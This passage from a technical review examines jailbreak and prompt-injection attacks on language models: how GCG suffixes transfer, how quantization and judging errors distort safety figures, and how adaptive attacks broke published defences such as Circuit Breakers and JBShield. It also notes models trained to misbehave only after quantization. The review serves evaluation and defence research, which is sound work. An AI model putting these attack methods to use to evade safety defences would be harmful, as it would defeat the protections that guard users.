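A prompt tuned on one model often fails on another, even when neither is compressed. Early results suggested otherwise. Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimized on Vicuna 7B transferred "nearly always" to larger Vicuna models, and that suffixes optimized on two Vicuna models worked on several commercial ones.

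Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how well adversarial suffixes transfer between models, using 13 open models. They optimized three suffixes on each of several sets of models and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful responses. Suffixes from Vicuna models worked to some extent on two other models with light safety training. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

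Part of this failure comes from the original search. On the larger Llama 2, suffixes raised harmful responses by only 4 points on average when tested on the model they were optimized on, so there was little to transfer. Two of the three suffixes optimized on both Llama 2 models together failed on both. Meade and colleagues note that suffixes that transfer to these models may still exist.

A jailbreak can fail because the attack is weak, even if the model's safety training is not strong. When Yang and colleagues took GCG prompts optimized on Llama 3 and tried them on Vicuna 7B, only 17.8% succeeded, although Vicuna is easy to jailbreak directly. They suspected that GCG's objective was too strict, since it rewards one exact opening to the answer when many others would do. After they loosened this requirement, success on Vicuna rose to 88.2%. The target model was the same both times, so the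 low success rate was due to the original attack.

The change also raised success on Llama 3 itself from 31.5% to 85.2% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 27.6 points to 0.3. So even in a direct attack, standard GCG can miss most of the jailbreaks that a better search finds. This weakens any conclusion drawn from GCG's 66.1% on the AWQ model.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied transfer on a larger scale. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models, including the Vicuna 13B that Belkhiter and colleagues used. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. The best predictor of success was how far a suffix moved the model's activations away from its refusal direction. For request $i$ and suffix $j$, they measured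 this push as

$$\Delta_{ij}=\langle a_i,\,v\rangle-\langle a_{ij},\,v\rangle,$$

where $v$ is the refusal direction, $a_i$ the activations for the request alone and $a_{ij}$ the activations with the suffix added. This suggests how transfer to a quantized model could fail while refusal stays the same. Chhabra and Khalili found that quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged. But a suffix that only just pushes the original model far enough could fall short after rounding alters the activations slightly. A new search could then find a suffix with a large enough push on the quantized model.

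Transferred prompts can also make a weak model look strong. In *MixAT*, PAIR succeeded on 97.5% of requests when it attacked the undefended Zephyr 7B directly. Prompts that PAIR had written against two copies of Zephyr trained to resist jailbreaks succeeded on only 60% and 62.5% of requests when used on the undefended model. Many of these prompts had failed on the copies too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transfer. Still, anyone who tested the undefended model only with these prompts would have underestimated its vulnerability.

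Newer models show a similar pattern for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that GCG text optimized on a small Qwen3 model succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models may well be more resistant, but transferred text alone cannot show by how much.

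### From full precision to fewer bits

Suffixes should transfer more easily from a model to its quantized version than between model families, because the quantized version is much closer to the original. But a change even smaller than quantization can stop a suffix from working. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on models in one 16-bit number format and tested the suffixes in another during the search. For 50% of requests to Vicuna 7B and 8% of requests to Llama 2, the search found at least one suffix that worked in the first format but not in the second.

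These figures show that GCG often passes through suffixes that depend on the exact arithmetic. They are not rates of transfer failure, because a run counted if it produced even one such suffix at any point.

Rounding to four bits can also disrupt attacks that alter the weights instead of the prompt. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that the attack success rate on a tampered Llama 3.2 model stayed at about 84% after 8-bit quantization but fell to 39.6% after 4-bit quantization.

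*MixAT* offers a useful comparison with the Vicuna study for direct attacks on a quantized model. It tests Zephyr 7B with and without 4-bit quantization on 40 requests, apparently with attacks generated separately for each version.

| Success on Zephyr 7B (%) | Unquantized | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| PAP | 72.5 | 87.5 |
| PAIR | 100 | 97.5 |
| AutoDAN | 95.0 | 90.0 |
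| GCG | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| At least one attack in the full set | 100 | 100 |

The GCG gap is two requests, well within the variation between runs on the 4-bit model. Plain requests succeeded more often after quantization, as they had on Vicuna with AWQ. PAP also succeeded more often, so its fall on Vicuna is unlikely to reflect a general effect of quantization.

Zephyr was so easy to jailbreak that a small gain in resistance would be hard to see. The paper's two versions of Zephyr that were trained at full precision to resist jailbreaks provide a better test. At least one attack succeeded on 90% of the 40 requests to the first version before 4-bit quantization and 87.5% after it, a difference of one request. For the second, the rate fell from 22.5% to 15%, a difference of three requests. Quantization may have added a little resistance, but far less than the gains of 28 to 50 percentage points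 that transferred prompts suggested for Vicuna.

In 2025, *Compressed but Compromised?* reported that quantization down to 4 bits and pruning of 10% to 30% make models harder to jailbreak, while heavier compression makes them easier to jailbreak. The Vicuna results are a reason to check whether the attacks behind any such finding were rerun on the compressed model, because rerunning them on Vicuna alone removed between 46% and 75% of the apparent gain in resistance.

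## Quantized Qwen3, incoherent answers and disagreeing judges

Testing with plain harmful requests avoids the problem of transfer, but competence loss and judging errors can still distort the result. Agnihotri and colleagues give figures for both in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They compared Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with three quantized versions: INT8 and INT4, which store the weights as 8-bit and 4-bit integers, and AWQ. Each version answered 300 requests from each of four test sets after seeing five examples, which made its answers more coherent. Another language model judged the answers.

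| Qwen3-4B (%) | 16-bit | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.67 | 13.33 | 11.00 | 19.00 |
| Complied with requests to deceive (DeceptionBench) | 42.67 | 47.00 | 45.33 | 53.67 |
| Followed explicit instructions (InFoBench) | 83.33 | 80.33 | 77.67 | 82.33 |
| Handled ordinary users' requests (WildChat) | 66.00 | 62.67 | 62.33 | 57.67 |

The AWQ version complied with 33 harmful requests and the original with 44, but this apparent gain in safety could easily be due to chance ($p\approx0.18$ by a z-test). A paired test might be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report how many outcomes changed. For example, if 21 requests changed from compliance to refusal and 10 changed the other way, $p$ would be about 0.07.

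The AWQ version also followed 17 fewer of the 300 explicit instructions ($p\approx0.08$), so some of its lower compliance may be failure to carry out a request. It complied with slightly more requests to deceive, whereas a general increase in refusal would have made it comply with fewer. The AWQ result is therefore not evidence of added safety.

INT4's rise from 44 to 57 harmful requests is within noise too ($p\approx0.16$). The requests to deceive provide better evidence that INT4 weakened the model's safeguards, since compliance rose by 33 requests ($p\approx0.007$). In a separate test with 426 SORRY-Bench requests and a different judge, compliance rose from 35.92% to 44.13% ($p\approx0.014$).

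### When nonsense counts as compliance

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to lose far more of its safety, with measured compliance on 450 SORRY-Bench requests rising from 56.67% at 16 bits to 77.56% at INT4. But many of the INT4 answers were repetitive loops. When a user asked for an insult, for example, the model repeated variations on the word "insinuating" without insulting anyone or refusing.

To count such answers, Agnihotri and colleagues looked at every run of three consecutive words or tokens in an answer and computed the share that were repeats:

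$$R=\frac{N_{\text{total}}-N_{\text{unique}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

They called an answer incoherent if $R$ exceeded 30%. By this measure, 3.11% of answers were incoherent at 16 bits and 42% at INT4.

The paper doesn't report how many answers were both compliant and coherent, but its totals give a range. At INT4, 349 answers were counted as compliant and only 261 were coherent, so at least 88 incoherent answers were counted as compliant. Between 160 answers (if all 189 incoherent answers were counted as compliant) and 261 answers were both coherent and compliant, or 36% to 58% of requests. The same calculation gives 54% to 57% for the 16-bit model. Measured compliance rose by 21 points, but coherent compliance could have risen by at most about 4 points or fallen by as much as 21.

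These limits depend on a crude test of coherence. An answer could give usable instructions before it starts to loop, and fluent nonsense contains few repeats. Still, 77.56% is clearly a poor estimate of how often the INT4 model gave harmful help.

Some common competence tests would not have revealed the damage. The INT4 model lost little on multiple-choice tests that only compare the probabilities of fixed answers, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.89% to 48.84%. But its score on writing computer programs fell from 41.46% to 9.15%. Responding to a jailbreak also requires writing, so a competence check for a modified model should include a writing task.

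### How judges score unusable answers

A keyword rule counts loops and gibberish as compliance, but StrongREJECT, a set of written scoring criteria, treats them in the opposite way. Nguyen and colleagues give its formula as

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. Gibberish with the lowest ratings scores 0, exactly like a refusal. That is correct if the score is meant to measure useful harmful help. But a model that had lost both its refusals and its ability to write would score as perfectly resistant.

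Other tests count unusable answers as safe by definition. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, expected answers such as "agree" or "disagree" to many of their questions and classed anything else as a refusal. They acknowledge that a model may answer this way because it has not understood the question. In their privacy tests, they counted such an answer as safe because it revealed nothing.

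Truncated answers cause a different problem. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, limited replies to 128 tokens and forced each one to begin with a few compliant words. A model-based judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while Kaya, reading a sample, put the figure at 38.3%. Many replies began to comply just before the limit. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the judge usually did so only if the harmful content itself appeared. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached the limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it.

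Unusual formatting can also mislead a judge. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared seven compression methods and checked their harmfulness classifier against human labels. It matched the human labels on 91% of 100 answers overall but on only 8 of the 13 answers to jailbreak prompts. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 86%. The classifier marked a refusal as harmful because the model had followed an instruction to replace letters with digits. It also marked harmful answers as safe when they had no punctuation or were wrapped in computer code. Von Rad and colleagues argue that such errors matter less when comparing models, since the same judge scores every model. That is true only if compression doesn't change how often the model follows the odd formatting instructions, but compression damaged instruction-following in their own tests.

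No judge is consistently stricter than the others. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the translation attack scored 96.0% by keywords, 62.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% by the StrongREJECT criteria. It ranked first of eight attacks with the first two judges and last with StrongREJECT. DeepInception, an attack that asks for nested fictional scenes, succeeded in none of 150 cases according to the classifier and in 56 according to the StrongREJECT criteria.

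### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts make judging errors more damaging. In the same study, Llama 2 answered plain requests 100 times each. The StrongREJECT criteria counted a success for half of the requests, the classifier for 80%, and the keyword rule for all of them. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Many of the successes counted by the keyword rule were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

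False successes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real ones do. If a judge wrongly counts 0.1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is about 10%. If compression makes the model ramble more and that error rate rises to 1%, the chance rises to about 63%. A test with 100 attempts per request could then show a large loss of safety even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

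The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 answers, and DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with one. When the team allowed each attack at most five answers, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. Comparing an original model with a modified one therefore requires the same number of attempts on both, and preferably results at several attempt limits.

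### Exact gradients through rounded weights

A direct attack on a quantized model may fail because it lacks a usable gradient, which is one possible reason GCG did worse on the AWQ version of Vicuna. Agnihotri and colleagues found a simple way to rule out this cause for models that round only their weights. Their INT4 model runs on fast integer routines that cannot be differentiated, so they built a second copy for computing gradients.

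The copy starts from the same rounding. In each group of 128 weights, let $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest. The gap between the 16 levels is $\Delta=(w_{\max}-w_{\min})/15$, and each weight $w$ becomes approximately

$$\hat w=w_{\min}+\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right).$$

If a group's weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, the gap between levels is 0.05 and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. The copy stores 0.10 as an ordinary 16-bit number and uses ordinary arithmetic. An attacker changes only the input, so the gradient doesn't involve the rounding step, and backpropagation gives the copy's exact gradient. The team verified that the copy's weights matched the INT4 model's bit for bit.

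The method is more accurate than the straight-through estimator used on binary image classifiers, but it doesn't work for models that also round their activations.

The quantized model and its copy may do their arithmetic slightly differently even with identical weights, so the final prompts still need testing on the real quantized model. Kaya made similar copies of two other models, and the first token of the answer matched on at least 99.5% of prompts. Yet on the first 150 prompts, 4-bit rounding seemed to raise Qwen2.5-3B's harmful compliance by 4.7 points in the real model and 0.7 in the copy. On all 562 prompts, the increases were closer, at 6.2 and 4.8 points.

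Agnihotri and colleagues used their copy to optimize a suffix meant to work on the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B but not on the 16-bit one, then tested it on the real INT4 model with 426 new requests. The suffix mostly changed how answers began. Compliance rose from 44% to 46% with the suffix according to SORRY-Bench's own judge, a difference of nine requests, but from 46% to 80% according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases.

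### Studies that report weaker safeguards

The evidence that quantization weakens safeguards is mixed, though many papers treat the claim as settled. *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) attacked three Llama models with TAP, in which one language model writes and refines many variants of a prompt and discards the weak ones. Each version of each model was attacked separately, so poor transfer between versions cannot explain the results. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

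| TAP success on 50 requests (%) | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 38 | 42 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 44 | 50 | 96 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48 | 60 | 50 | 90 |

The 2-bit models were clearly easier to jailbreak according to GPT-4o, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether these models could still write useful answers. At 4 and 8 bits, both Llama 3 models looked harder to jailbreak, and they suggest that moderate quantization may be a "sweet spot" for robustness. The 8-bit results make this doubtful, because rounding to 8 bits changes a model very little, so a fall of 26 points on one model and a rise of 12 on another probably have some other cause. The quantized models used GGUF, a file format that usually comes with its own software, so prompt formatting or sampling settings may have changed along with the precision. The team ran each test three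 times but reported a single rate, with no measure of variation between runs.

Hong and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour, including fairness, privacy and ethics, in three models with 13 billion parameters. With GPTQ or AWQ, 4-bit versions scored about as well as the originals, while 3-bit versions did significantly worse on several measures. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) points out that the study did not test jailbreaks. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence for quantized models, still cites it as evidence that such models are "far more susceptible" to attack.

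*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. It tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters on plain harmful requests and on answer quality. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, the refusal rate on harmful requests was 12 to 68 percentage points lower than in the original models, while quality scores fell by less than 2 points or rose. Formats whose names begin with Q belong to the GGUF family, and the digit after the Q gives the approximate number of bits per weight.

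| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 |

A second model-based judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All the large losses remained under its labels, so judging error is unlikely to explain them, though two language models can make the same mistake. It is harder to explain why the quality score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which measures similarity to reference answers, rose by more than 8 points with both AWQ and GPTQ. Rounding should not improve a model that much, so the prompt format or answer length may also have changed.

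Von Rad and colleagues also found a weakness in GPTQ. On a scale where higher means safer, Llama 3.1 8B's jailbreak score fell from 86.97 to 37.00 with GPTQ and rose to 92.36 with SmoothQuant, which rounds weights and activations to 8 bits. These figures may be unreliable because the classifier behind them did poorly on jailbreak answers, and because several scores are identical to the second decimal for different models and tests, which suggests errors in the table. Across 17 compressed models, the study found practically no correlation between overall safety and retained performance ($\rho=-0.04$).

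*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and calls the evidence on quantization after training inconclusive. It finds more consistent harm from quantization-aware training, which trains the model further while simulating the rounding. The extra training could be responsible, since Kumar and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for other purposes were usually much easier to jailbreak. Part of the evidence is also misclassified, because the review draws on the Vicuna study, which wrongly counted AWQ as quantization-aware training.

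An attacker can also train a model so that it misbehaves only after quantization. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) reports success rates for such models as low as 2.50% before quantization and as high as 96.15% after.

### Why the method and the number of bits matter

Fewer bits mean larger rounding errors. With evenly spaced levels, $b$ bits divide the range of a group of weights into $2^b-1$ gaps, which gives 255 gaps for 8 bits, 15 for 4 and 3 for 2. The gaps are 17 times as wide at 4 bits as at 8, and five times as wide at 2 bits as at 4. This fits the small changes that the more careful studies found at 8 bits, and the severe damage at 2 bits.

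The size of the rounding error alone cannot explain why 4-bit versions of the same model behave so differently. Kaya tested whether the pattern of the errors matters too. If $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the error from 4-bit rounding, the quantized model has weights $W+E$. Kaya compared it with seven models whose errors were the same size but had a different pattern. One had weights $W-E$, which reverses the sign of every error. The other six had shuffled errors or random noise.

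The study ran these comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. Llama received 400 jailbreak prompts with no prefilled reply. The table lists the change in compliance from each model's 16-bit version, in percentage points.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
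| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Whether these models refused more or less depended mainly on which weights moved up and which moved down, and this differs between methods because each rounds differently. Reversing the errors also reversed the estimated change, and doubling them increased it. Random errors had hardly any effect on average, though they should have moved the models in the same direction as the real errors if any disturbance could cause the change. The evidence is less clear for Llama, where the three shuffled versions alone lowered compliance by an average of almost 5 points.

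Knowing the method isn't enough to predict the result either. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests by 21 to 23 points. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ version of a model with the same name and size was about as compliant with jailbreak prompts as the original, and the GPTQ version was 5.2 points less compliant. The two studies used different prompts and different quantization software. They did agree on Q4_K_M, which caused little change in either study.

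Llama's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 10.3 points after 4-bit quantization, from 45.0% to 34.8%. This is one of the best-supported cases of a quantized model complying less. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit model did on 13, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The 8-bit model showed no such change. A second judge found a 7.2-point drop, and the drop persisted with longer replies. Nobody had tuned the prompts on the 16-bit model, so the drop is unlikely to be a transfer failure like the ones on Vicuna.

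But the 4-bit model also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the 16-bit model. The odds of compliance fell by about 35% for the harmful prompts, and the odds of a full answer fell by about 41% for the harmless ones. The 4-bit model therefore seems more likely to refuse the jailbreak style, not better at recognizing harm. When Kaya forced replies to the harmful prompts to begin with a short compliant phrase, the difference between the two models almost disappeared (−1.3 points). The study did not search for new jailbreaks against the 4-bit model, so the 10.3-point difference applies to these prompts and not to the best attack.

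## Twelve language-model defences under stronger attacks

The evidence for many published language-model defences also comes from tests with fixed prompts or generic attacks. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve of these defences with large budgets and attacks tuned to each one. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero.

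The team tested two of the defences against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Three of the twelve change the model's weights. The others leave the model unchanged and add instructions, a detector or a hidden check.

The four families of attack were gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers. For each defence, the team picked the family they expected to work best. They also checked the successes by hand, because an automated attack can end up exploiting the scoring instead of the model. The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four detectors come from tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

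| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | 99 |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95 |
| | RPO | 98 |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | 100 |
| | StruQ | 100 |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Separate detector | PromptGuard | 94 |
| | Protect AI | 90 |
| | Model Armor | 90 |
| | PIGuard | 71 |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95 |
| | Data Sentinel | over 80 |

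These rates can't be used to rank the defences because the benchmarks and attacks differ. PIGuard resisted the attacks best among the detectors, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard on, compared with 74% without it. A detector that blocks so much ordinary work will stop some attacks even if it isn't good at recognizing them.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it, so persistent search alone accounted for most of the attack's success.

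The original results may still be correct for the attacks the designers used. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also retests published defences against attackers who know them, and it describes its results as coming from a harder test, not as correcting the original papers.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive search

Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. Its own fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive search succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested.

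| Attack success (%), fixed attack / search | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 / 100 | 28 / 99 | 21 / 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 / 100 | 28 / 99 | 25 / 100 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5 / 96 | 1 / 99 | 4 / 99 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 / 75 | 0 / 47 | 0 / 69 |

The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On GPT-5 Mini it never succeeded, so adding a defence could not have lowered its success rate.

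GPT-5 Mini is also the exception under search. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47% over 80 scenarios ($p<0.001$, z-test). It may have made the model more resistant, or may only have slowed the search. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

### People and automated attacks

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking the defended systems. For every challenge, at least one of them found an attack that worked. The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The participants collectively succeeded on all of them, while the search succeeded on 69%.

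That comparison favours the participants, because many people tried each scenario while the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. The results were closer for individual participants. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks image models far more reliably than a person could. Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, and they generally recommend attacks that work with the text directly. They also advise designers to spend some time attacking their own defences by hand.

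### How Circuit Breakers changes a model

Of the twelve defences, Circuit Breakers is the most relevant here because, like pruning and quantization, it changes the model's weights. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) to interrupt harmful answers while the model is writing them. They reasoned that the activations behind a harmful answer should be much the same whichever jailbreak led to it, so a defence that disrupts them would not need to anticipate every attack.

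The training uses harmful texts $x_s$ and ordinary texts $x_r$, which include normal conversations and, for Llama 3, extra refusals. Let $r_0(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text and $r(x)$ those of the model in training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(r_0(x_s),r(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|r_0(x_r)-r(x_r)\big\|_2.$$

The term with $c_s$ pushes the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to their old direction. The term with $c_r$ keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. At the start all the weight is on $c_s$, and by the end the two weights are equal.

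A model that begins a harmful answer should then drift into a refusal or nonsense. Part of the intended protection is therefore that the model loses competence only in harmful answers, much like the effect of Orgad and colleagues' pruning.

The reported gains were large. The table shows five of the ten tests and the average of all ten.

| Attack success (%) | Llama 3 8B | With Circuit Breakers | Mistral 7B | With Circuit Breakers |
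|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Answer started for the model | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Average of ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

Llama 3's general competence hardly changed, with its average on a set of standard benchmarks falling from 68.8 to 68.3. But it refused 6.2% of ordinary users' requests, up from 2.2%. The evaluation was broader than most and included several white-box attacks, but the team did not design an attack around the way Circuit Breakers works.

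### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

PAIR, which only exchanges text with the model, did better against Circuit Breakers than GCG, which uses the model's gradients. This is one of the five warning signs of masking from work on image classifiers. It is strong evidence of masking in image classifiers, because gradient attacks almost always succeed on ordinary ones, but much weaker evidence in language models, because gradient attacks often fail even on undefended models.

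In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked the unmodified Qwen3-4B with PAIR, which succeeded on 98% of requests, and GCG, which succeeded on 36%. They ran GCG for only ten steps, far fewer than the usual 500, but a full run can also miss many attacks that would work. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) ran GCG for 500 steps on an ordinary Llama 3 8B, and it succeeded on 35% of requests. The same search succeeded on 73% with a better objective.

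A black-box attack that does better is therefore normal for text. What matters is whether its advantage grows after the modification. If $B$ is the success rate of the black-box attack and $W$ that of the white-box attack, the change in the gap is

$$\Delta=(B_{\text{mod}}-W_{\text{mod}})-(B_{\text{orig}}-W_{\text{orig}}).$$

For Circuit Breakers, $\Delta=(7.5-2.5)-(18.7-44.5)$, or about 31 points, on Llama 3 and also about 31 points on Mistral. GCG outperformed PAIR on both original models but did worse than PAIR on both modified ones.

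The size of $\Delta$ can be misleading when success rates are close to zero. If Circuit Breakers had stopped both attacks on Llama 3, the gap between them would have changed by 26 points without any masking. But stopping both could not have put PAIR ahead of GCG. GCG kept only 6% of its original success on Llama 3, while PAIR kept 40%.

Qwen3-4B shows the opposite pattern. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared it with SafeRL, a version given further safety training with reinforcement learning. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original model to 75% on SafeRL, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. PAIR's lead over GCG therefore shrank from 62 points to 8, so these results give no reason to suspect that the training masked the gradients.

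Even a growing gap does not prove masking, because a modification could make a model genuinely better at resisting GCG's strange suffixes while helping less against PAIR's ordinary prose. For Circuit Breakers, stronger attacks help distinguish masking from this uneven but real resistance.

### Masking or weak search in Circuit Breakers

The result for input embeddings was already suspicious. This attack adjusts the vectors that represent words inside the model, rather than the words themselves, with no limit on how far the vectors move. It succeeded on only 9.6% of requests to the modified Llama 3, and the failure of an unlimited attack is another of the warning signs.

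Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the attack. They used a different optimizer, started from a meaningful instruction instead of a string of identical letters, and generated 20 answers per request during the attack. The first two changes alone raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. With all three, the attack succeeded on every request to both models.

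Generating 20 answers also gives the judge 20 chances to err. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample of answers and found one false success among 20, but the same model's other answers to that request included real successes. They also found three overlooked successes among 20 answers the judge had marked as failures, so the judge probably didn't inflate the result.

The same attack also succeeded on every request to three models without Circuit Breakers, so it shows that the defence can be broken, but not whether the modified models are harder to break than the originals. The attack also requires access to the model's weights. Schwinn and Geisler consider it unrealistically strong for closed models and suggest it mainly as a sanity check.

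Geisler and colleagues trace part of GCG's weakness to its fixed target. It tunes the prompt $x$ towards one agreeable opening $y^*$, not towards an answer $y$ that is harmful as a whole:

$$\max_x P(y^*\mid x)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\big].$$

Here $R(y)$ is a judge's score for how harmful the answer is. Even on an ordinary model, an attack can make the agreeable opening likely without producing a harmful answer. On Gemma 1.1 7B, GCG made the opening more than 60% likely, but the model then continued harmlessly. Circuit Breakers makes this mismatch worse because it trains the model to break off a harmful answer after it has begun.

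Replacing GCG's objective with the judge's score raised the attack's success rate against Circuit Breakers on Llama 3 from 2% to 23%. Also giving the attack harmful answers from the original model as a starting point raised it to 50%. The paper's abstract compares this 50% with the original 2%, but the 50% covers only requests where an attack on the original model had succeeded, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The paper also notes that the modified model often began to stutter late in its answers, which may have made some of the successes less useful to an attacker.

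These results suggest that the earlier attacks failed mainly because their search was weak. Both improved attacks relied on the modified model's gradients, so those gradients must have contained useful information. On the ordinary Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with random word changes and used the new objective only to choose among them. This beat standard GCG by a large margin, so GCG's objective was a bigger handicap than a poor gradient would have been.

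Some masking may also have contributed. Schwinn and Geisler found the original embedding attack very sensitive to its step size, and their replacement optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient component. Zou and colleagues had noticed that activations often grew much larger once the circuit breaker took effect. Larger activations could distort the size of the gradients without destroying their direction, but nobody tested this explanation directly.

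The improved GCG still succeeded on only 23% of requests to the modified Llama 3, against 73% for the original. But Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack, which needed the model's text and probabilities but no gradients, succeeded on all the HarmBench requests they tried against Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers therefore seems to make harmful answers harder to find without removing many of them.

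### A detector based on internal signals

JBShield, another defence that relies on activations, had a similar history. It measures two signals inside the model, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its designers tested it with a version of GCG adapted to the detector and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built an attack that made the model comply while keeping one of JBShield's two signals low. This worked because JBShield flags a jailbreak only when both signals are high. The attack's success rate averaged 46.2% across five settings, with a high of 53.4%. It was 30.7% against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's behaviour. JBShield's designers had also used an adaptive attack, but it targeted the wrong combination of signals.

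Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that checks activations in several layers. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They were testing their own defence, as JBShield's designers had, so the 7% should count as provisional until other people attack the replacement.

### What an attack costs

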